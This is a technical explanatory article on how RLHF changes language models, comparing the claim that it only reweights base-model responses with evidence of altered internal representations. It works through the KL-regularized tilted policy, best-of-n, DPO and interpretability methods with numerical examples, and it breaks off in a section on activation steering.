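# How RLHF changes a language model: reweighting its responses versus altering its internal representations

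## What RLHF does, and what the reranking claim says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year, and leading developers have used versions of it since.

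A common view is that RLHF adds nothing new to a model and only "reranks" the answers it could already write after pretraining, making good ones more likely than bad ones. If this is right, a model that refuses a dangerous request after RLHF can still produce the answer under some other conditions, and no amount of preference data will give a model an ability it didn't gain in pretraining.

### From base model to assistant

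A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its computation, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given, including questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. It also shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there, it continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

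Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the form of a response. People write example responses to prompts, and training makes those responses more likely, token by token. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually covers only the response. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

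SFT requires people to write good answers, while comparisons only require them to recognize good ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, points out that recognizing a good answer is often much easier. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine responses give 36. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy.

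The comparisons train a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the final layer that outputs token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead, the reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model connects these scores to people's choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

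The difference between two scores is thus the log odds that a labeler picks the first response. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these odds. The formula assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that labelers' choices measure it with some noise. This is a simplification when people want different things. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler picked and $y_l$ is the other one.

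The last stage starts from two copies of the SFT model. One is the policy, which trains. The other is the reference model, which stays frozen. A loop then runs many thousands of times: draw a prompt, sample a response from the policy, score it with the reward model, update the policy's weights. The quantity to maximize is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

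where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the response. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's distribution lies from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and hard optimization turns up responses that it overrates. The ideal solution is a tilted distribution, in which each response keeps its reference probability times an exponential of its reward, up to normalization. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution straight from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

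This training takes far less computing than pretraining. For their largest model, Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days on SFT and 60 on reinforcement learning (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second). *Large Language Models* (2026) compares these figures with a much larger one for pretraining. The effect on users was still large. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to hold more knowledge, so the result suggests that much of what people like in an assistant comes from making better use of what the model learned in pretraining. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the smaller model had also been through SFT.

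### From one comparison to a weight update

In a prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Response A warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests practicing once quickly and choosing one or two main points, and then recommends rest. Response B tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking. A labeler picks A. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

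Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. Bradley–Terry then gives A a 43% chance of winning, since σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.43, or about 0.85. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is −(1 − 0.43) = −0.57, so a step of gradient descent adjusts the reward model's weights to raise A's score relative to B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores might be 1.5 and 0.3, which gives A a 77% chance.

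So far the assistant itself is unchanged. Now the policy receives the same prompt and, let us say, happens to produce both responses. Their mean score is 0.9, so A lies 0.6 above the mean and B 0.6 below it. Leaving the KL penalty aside, which is zero until the policy and the reference model part ways, the basic policy-gradient rule changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \propto 0.6\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(A\mid x) \;-\; 0.6\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(B\mid x)$$

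Each gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the update raises the probability of each of A's tokens in its context and lowers the probability of each of B's. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, reuses each batch of responses for several such updates and limits how much they can change the policy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that PPO alters the objective so that changing a response's probability by more than, say, 20% brings no further gain. If A began with a probability of 1 in 1,000, raising it above 1.2 in 1,000 would bring no further gain until the policy draws new samples.

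The update used only responses that the policy had sampled, and nobody wrote a better answer for it to imitate. A response that is never sampled is never scored. Much of the reranking claim's intuitive appeal comes from this. But the update changed weights that the policy uses for every prompt, so the step that made A more likely also slightly shifted the answers to prompts about exams, job interviews and the boiling point of water. The procedure doesn't guarantee that thousands of such steps will merely reorder the policy's original responses.

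### Three levels at which a model can change

A model can change in its distribution over responses, its activations and its weights. The distribution gives the probability of each response to a prompt, and users see responses sampled from it. Activations are the numbers the network computes to produce that distribution. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each token position has a vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as the channel through which the parts of the network communicate. A final matrix turns the last vector into token probabilities. An internal representation is a pattern in these activations that encodes some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true.

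For a given text, a model's weights determine its activations and its output distribution, so if the distribution changes, the weights must have changed. But the weights can change without changing the distribution. For example, renumbering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output the same. Training could change only the final matrix, which would alter the distribution but none of the vectors computed before it. It could also substantially change the middle layers and still produce nearly the same answers. Comparisons between models have to use the same text, because if each model processes its own response, their activations will differ simply because the responses do.

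Reranking, in the strict sense, means sampling several responses, scoring them and returning the best. It leaves the model unchanged, so it affects none of the three levels. RLHF uses the reward model during training and changes the network's weights. When the trained model is in use, it generates one response, token by token, without ranking a list. "Reranking" can therefore describe only the net effect on outputs. The trained model behaves as if someone had changed the probabilities of the earlier model's possible responses, so "reweighting" is the better word.

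### The claim as three questions

People who say that RLHF "only reranks" usually mean several things at once, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Outputs.** Does training only change the probabilities of responses that the model could already produce?
- **Representations.** Does the network encode the same properties in the same patterns of activation as before?
- **Abilities.** Can the trained model still do what the base model could do, including things it no longer does by default?

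Two networks with quite different internals can produce the same distribution over responses, so evidence that RLHF only reweights the outputs doesn't show whether it changed the representations. A representation can also remain in the network after the readout, the computation that turns it into an answer, stops using it. A researcher with access to the activations can then still recover the information, but a user may find no prompt that brings it out.

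Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, call a change in output "mechanistically ambiguous" for this reason, and they give a formula for the ambiguity. Take a behavior such as sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to believe. Near the observed data, they approximate its probability on input $x$ as

$$p(x) \approx \sigma\big(\beta^\top [\,z(x)+\tau\,]\big), \qquad z(x)=U^\top \phi(x)$$

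Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations, $U$ picks out the few dimensions along which the behavior varies, and $z(x)$ is the input's position within them. The readout is $\beta$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient.) If sycophancy falls after training, there are three possible explanations, which can't be told apart by counting sycophantic answers. $U$ may have changed, so that the network represents the behavior differently; $z(x)$ may have changed, so that inputs land elsewhere within the same dimensions; or the readout $\beta$ may have weakened.

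Researchers disagree about which of these happens, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the existing accounts as "seemingly contradictory". Most accounts take one of three views. The reweighting view is that preference training makes some of the base model's existing responses more likely and does little else. Opponents of this view hold that training also gives the model features, skills or responses that the base model lacked in practice. The readout view is that training leaves representations largely unchanged but changes how the network uses them.

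The boundaries between these views are not sharp. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists earlier findings, including gains that reuse mechanisms from the starting model, fine-tuning that acts as a thin wrapper around existing abilities, and DPO that bypasses an ability without removing it. Supporters of the reweighting view and of the readout view could each cite all of these as evidence.

### Tools for looking inside a model

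The evidence on representations comes from a handful of techniques. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France", and statements like it can illustrate most of these techniques.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new statements, their truth can be decoded from the activations. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model uses the information. To compare the base model with the assistant, a researcher can train a fresh probe on each, which tests whether the information is still present, or apply the base model's probe unchanged to the assistant, which tests whether it is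 still present in the same form.

A **direction** is a vector in activation space along which a property varies. Du and colleagues find one for truth by averaging the activations over true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents it as the theoretical basis of **steering**, which means adding a direction $v$ to a model's activations while it runs, so that $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$, and seeing whether the behavior changes accordingly. If steering along the truth direction makes the model label false statements as true, the direction has a causal influence on the answer, which a probe alone could not establish.

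**Activation patching** copies activations from one run into another. Du and colleagues first run a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and store its activations. They then run the same statement with "Seattle" in place of "Paris" and replace the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one. They measure the effect using the logarithm of P("TRUE")/P("FALSE") in the model's verdict. If a single replacement changes "FALSE" to "TRUE", that location carries the relevant knowledge. Researchers can also copy an activation from the base model into an assistant with the same architecture and check whether the assistant can still use it. This comes closest to a direct test of whether an old representation still functions after training, though Zhang and colleagues note that such interventions can introduce artifacts.

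A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more properties than they have neurons. **Sparse autoencoders** address this by learning to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of features, drawn from a dictionary that typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has dimensions. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on total feature activity, so most features are inactive on any given input. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as food. The reconstruction is never perfect, however, and small errors can build up in later layers. Two models are also hard to compare using separately trained dictionaries, because their features do not match one to one. Using one dictionary for both models solves this, but it may miss features of the second model that are not in the dictionary.

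### Which stage of training a result is about

Many studies of "what RLHF does" compare a base model with a finished assistant. That assistant has been through SFT and preference training, and now often reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a known answer or a unit test. According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Any difference between the base model and the assistant reflects the combined effect of all the training stages. Wang and colleagues add that comparisons of public base and assistant models are also confounded by differences in data, training length and implementation.

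Du and colleagues partly separate the stages by studying SFT-only models alongside the finished ones. But their SFT-only Llama model comes from the Tülu project and the finished one from Meta, so the two differ in more than preference training.

Better designs start every run from the same model. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained nine versions from one checkpoint, some with SFT, some with DPO and some with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in work on verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues also started SFT and DPO from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the two methods changed its internals to different degrees. Lambert compares outputs alone, showing how the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model explains RLHF before and after DPO. The two answers contain similar information, but the later one is longer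 and has numbered points and bold headings. This is only one prompt, but the difference between the answers does come from the preference stage.

Even a clear result about DPO may not apply to RLHF with a reward model and fresh samples. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites work in which reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO increased the intensity of activations across the network, while the changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent. Findings from training on mathematics problems may not apply to RLHF either, because the reward there depends on whether the answer is correct, not on human preferences.

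## The mathematics of reweighting responses by reward

The reweighting view has an exact mathematical version. It describes the ideal policy: the distribution over responses that would maximize the RLHF objective if a network could produce any distribution at all. For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}_{\text{expected reward}}\;-\;\beta\,\underbrace{\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from the reference model}}$$

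The KL divergence is zero when the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL divergence into two terms, $H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The penalty therefore favors policies whose responses are varied and already likely under the reference model.

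### Solving for the ideal policy

The standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full, treats the probability of each response as a separate unknown. The probabilities must sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces this. Leaving out the prompt, the function to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\lambda\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)-1\Big)$$

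At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for the log probability gives $\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta+c$, where $c$ is the same for every response. The last step is to exponentiate both sides and choose $c$ so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

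This is the tilted distribution, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor, so the distribution stays the same. This is convenient because the Bradley–Terry model determines rewards only up to a constant.

A short substitution confirms that this is the only maximum. The formula rearranges to $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective gives

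$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Maximizing the RLHF objective is therefore the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to a fixed target, $\pi^*$. Any shortfall from the maximum, divided by $\beta$, is the remaining KL divergence, in nats. Both *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) use this identity.

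### A worked example

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the reference model has only three possible responses. Response A, "The sky reflects the ocean," is wrong and has probability 0.70. Response B, "Air scatters sunlight," has probability 0.25. Response C, "Air scatters blue light more than red," is the best and has probability 0.05. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, respectively. These numbers are invented.

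At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. These sum to Z ≈ 1.75, and dividing by Z gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. A smaller β weakens the penalty and makes the tilt steeper.

| | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00000003 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
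| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.9998 |
| Mean reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 2.99 |

At β = 1 the ideal policy still gives the wrong answer more often than either of the other answers, even though it maximizes the objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference model. The objective is 0.35 for the unchanged reference model and 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 for the ideal policy. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2, but its penalty is log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00, so its objective is −1.00.

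The competition between any two responses is easiest to see in log odds, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

The reference model gives A 14 times the probability of C, and log 14 ≈ 2.64. C's reward is 2 higher than A's, so C becomes more likely than A only when 2/β exceeds 2.64, that is, when β is below about 0.76.

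### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. To make this precise, they introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether the behavior is optimal, and set the probability of "yes" for a response to the exponential of its reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative, which they can be made by subtracting a constant.

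In the example, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0. Suppose a judge approves A with probability $e^{-2}$ ≈ 0.14, B with probability $e^{-1}$ ≈ 0.37, and C always. The judge approves about 24% of the reference model's responses, and the shares of A, B and C among those are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, which are exactly the ideal policy's probabilities at β = 1. Sampling from the reference model and keeping only the approved responses therefore reproduces the ideal policy's outputs without any training. This takes about four samples per answer at β = 1 and about ten at β = 0.5. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering and training as two ways of approximating the same posterior, the first by sampling and the second by fitting a network.

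Another option is to keep all the samples and weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ when fine-tuning the model to imitate them, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *RLHF in an SFT Way*. With the three responses above, the weights at β = 1 would be 0.57, 1.55 and 4.22. The loss is otherwise the same as in ordinary SFT. The resulting models scored 7.16% higher than DPO on average in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, and training was more than five times as fast as with GRPO. This is good evidence that reweighted imitation can achieve much of what RLHF does, although similar scores don't show that the two methods produce the same distribution.

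Calling the reward "evidence" is a choice of interpretation, since nobody observes that a response is optimal and exponentiating the reward is only one way to turn it into a likelihood. But this interpretation helps separate two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward model misjudges what people want, or the network may fail to match a correct target. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends the idea by treating RLHF as one of several ways to condition a model on evidence about preferences. Korbak found that using such feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than saving it for fine-tuning.

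Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain some experimental regularities. For example, Bai and colleagues found that expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. A similar relationship holds for the tilted distribution if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed. With standard deviation $s$, the tilt raises the mean reward by $s^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats, so the gain is $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. However, this relationship is across ideal policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed policies through training.

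### What happens without the penalty

If the objective is expected reward alone, the best policy always gives the response with the highest score. In the example, it answers C every time. When several responses share the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, including a policy that gives only one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent it, because the objective does not reward variety. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which maximizing reward made outputs less fluent or less diverse.

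*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how collapse develops during training. Under idealized learning dynamics, the log odds between two outcomes shift steadily toward the one with the higher reward. After training for a time $t$, the shift is $t$ times the reward gap, the same shift that a KL penalty with β = 1/t would allow. In this idealized setting, stopping early therefore has the same effect as the penalty, and training forever leads to collapse.

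Whether collapse is bad depends on what the model is for. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is valuable even when users want a single answer, because it reflects the model's uncertainty and allows methods that sample many answers and take the most common one. The opposing argument is that if people value variety, the reward should include it, and the policy should then maximize the reward. On this view, staying close to the reference distribution has no value in itself, and the penalty is there to guard against flawed rewards and unstable training.

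### How much the formula restricts

The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with probability zero under that model stays at zero, whatever its reward. This restriction rarely matters for real language models, because they give every token, and hence every response, some positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the ideal policy then also keeps every response above zero, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But a positive probability may be too small to matter. At β = 0.1, the policy in the example gives answer A about 3 times in 100 million.

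A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 6.9 offsets this, so the ideal policy could often give a response that nobody would ever see from the reference model. But the training loop will almost certainly never sample that response. The limits of sampling therefore do more than the formula to keep an actual policy close to the reference model's usual responses.

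The other consequence is that responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If a checker gave both B and C a reward of 1 for being correct, B would remain five times as likely as C at every value of β, even as their combined share approached 100%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the reference model and β together determine the target. They find that with equal rewards and a weak penalty, the target tends to concentrate its probability. A loss of diversity can therefore result from the objective itself, as well as from a fault in the optimization.

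The formula alone is compatible with almost any change in outputs. For any distribution $q$ over the responses that the reference model can give, setting the reward to $r=\beta\log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes the tilted distribution equal to $q$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this kind to make the ideal policy match a chosen target exactly. So saying that RLHF "only tilts the reference distribution" places no real limit on behavior without some information about the size of the rewards, the value of β or the KL divergence that training reaches. The reference is usually the SFT model, so the formula also doesn't directly compare an assistant with its base model.

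Actual networks also miss the target, because the derivation lets each prompt have its own distribution, while one set of weights has to serve every prompt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this matters most when β is small. Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, and the network can't represent the exact target. It can reach one policy that is valid 90% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and a much narrower one that is valid 99% of the time at 3 nats. The narrow policy gains 0.09 in reward and adds 2.5β to the KL penalty, so it is the better of the two once β falls below 0.036, even though the exact target at that β might be both valid and varied.

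### Comparison with reranking by best-of-n

Researchers call strict reranking with $n$ samples best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting probabilities for responses that all have different rewards:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(y)^n$.

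With four samples in the example, the system returns A only if all four are A, which has probability 0.70<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.24. It returns B with probability 0.95<sup>4</sup> − 0.70<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.57, and C with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.19. The mean reward is 0.95 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.46 nats. A formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a distance of only 0.08 nats from this distribution to the ideal policy at β = 1.

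The tilted and best-of-n distributions are close but not the same. The tilt achieves the highest possible mean reward for its KL divergence. At β ≈ 0.76 it is 0.46 nats from the reference model, as best-of-four is, but its probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 and its mean reward is 0.99. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so if C scored 100 instead of 2, best-of-four would still return it 19% of the time, while the tilted policy at β = 1 would almost always choose it. Best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as before, because it has only $n$ chances to draw it.

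Researchers often give the KL divergence of best-of-n as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for $n=4$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound and can be far above the true value. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 for any $n$, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its $n$ samples, which is common with long responses.

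The bound also limits reranking with a thousand samples to a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. If RLHF moves a policy further than this, no practical amount of reranking could reproduce the change. Yet over the range where both methods are practical, Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the ideal tilt being optimal, because the tilt maximizes mean reward rather than win rate. Trained policies falling short of the ideal could also help explain the result.

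Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the two methods agree exactly. Suppose a model outputs a number $y$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with reward $\beta(n-1)\log y$. The tilt multiplies the flat density by $y^{n-1}$, which, after normalization, gives the density of the largest of $n$ draws. For a single output, they prove that exact agreement requires the rewards to follow this exponential shape. That is possible only when the outputs are continuous, so the match can't be perfect for text, which is discrete. For long texts, they prove that the difference per token shrinks to zero if rewards add up along the text and $n$ grows exponentially with its length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens would need about 22,000 samples. "Reranking" is therefore a fair approximation to the tilt under some conditions, but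 carrying it out literally usually takes many samples.

### Direct preference optimization

Computing the tilted distribution directly would mean summing over every possible response to get $Z$. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by working backwards. The formula for the ideal policy implies that

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

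The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both responses to a prompt share the same $Z$, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then a function of the policy alone. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

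averaged over the preference pairs. Unlike the RLHF loop, this needs no samples from the policy. In the example at β = 1, the ideal policy raises the log probability of B by 0.44 and lowers that of A by 0.56. The difference is 1.00, exactly the gap between their rewards.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods share an objective only if the ideal RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. The example breaks this condition. With a reward gap of 2, people choose C over A 88% of the time, but at β = 1 the ideal policy gives A nearly twice as often as C. RLHF would stop there, because making C more likely would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. DPO's loss on a pair where C won keeps falling as C becomes more likely relative to A, so DPO pushes the policy past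 the RLHF optimum.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the reference model and β = 0.1. The reward term $(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta$ averaged 0.20, while the reference model's log odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.69. Such large gaps are normal because log probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. The team also trained reference models on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO starting from these models won 15–17% of comparisons on a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, while the team's own method, which adds a margin to the loss, won 24–28%.

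The theoretical result is narrower than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues note in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the ideal policy favors. If 100 people compared C with A and 88 chose C, the average loss over all 100 labels would be lowest at the RLHF optimum, even though that policy favors A. The divergence arises when each pair has only one label, because no opposing labels limit how far the policy moves toward the chosen response. In that case the loss has no finite minimum even for pairs that satisfy the condition, so "equivalence" means only that the two methods agree on which response should be favored.

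DPO and RLHF can give different results even with unlimited data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, but a policy that can't represent every distribution. DPO must then compromise between pairs, and the compromise depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In the paper's example, DPO lowers the expected reward, while RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. So if a DPO-trained model departs from the tilted distribution, that doesn't show that RLHF would do the same.

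### The tilt one token at a time

A network that matched the ideal policy would have to apply the tilt at each token. Let $s$ be the text so far, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might complete it. Summing the ideal policy over every response that begins with $s$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)V(s)/Z$. Dividing this quantity after the next token $a$ by its value before the token gives

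$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{V(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Multiplying these ratios along a whole response cancels everything except the last value, $e^{r/\beta}$, and the first, $Z$.

In the example, each word counts as one token. The reference model starts with "The" 70% of the time, which leads to A, and with "Air" 30% of the time, which leads to B or C. At β = 1, V is 1.75 before the first word. It rises to 3.50 after "Air" because B and C both score well, so the ideal policy doubles the probability of "Air" to 0.60. B and C share the next word, "scatters", so its probability doesn't change. At the third word, the probability of "blue" rises from 0.17 to 0.35, while that of "sunlight" falls from 0.83 to 0.65. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives back 0.39 for B and 0.21 for C.

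The probability of "Air" rises because of what tends to follow it, not because the word is good in itself. A network that implements the tilt therefore has to estimate, at every token, how well the possible continuations will score. The example needs only two such choices, but in a long answer an early word can commit the model to a whole line of argument, and the estimate must cover everything that might follow.

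Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive a version of this formula for rewards that add up token by token. It multiplies each next-token probability by one factor for the token's immediate reward and another for expected future rewards. The second factor depends on how many tokens remain, so the ideal policy may give different next-token probabilities for the same context near the end of a response than near the beginning. This dependence fades far from the end of a long response.

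The formula determines the probabilities but not how a network computes them, so training could match the tilted distribution exactly in different ways. If the base model already encodes whether an explanation is heading toward a correct answer, training only has to connect that information to the choice of the next token. Training could also build new features that predict the reward, changing many layers in the process.

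## Methods that change internal representations directly

The RLHF objective depends on a network's activations only through the probabilities they produce. Other methods work on the activations directly. Some train the network so that its activations at certain layers match a target. Others change an activation at a chosen point, either by adding to it while the model runs or by rewriting the weights that produce it.

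These methods are a useful comparison when assessing the claim that RLHF leaves representations unchanged. They show what deliberately changing a representation can do, and in some experiments they improve the model's answers about as much as preference training does.

### Activation steering

Steering changes the activation $h$ at one layer to $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets how far the activation moves along the direction $v$. Steering can test whether $v$ affects the model's behavior, and can also control that behavior. The weights stay the same, so setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model.

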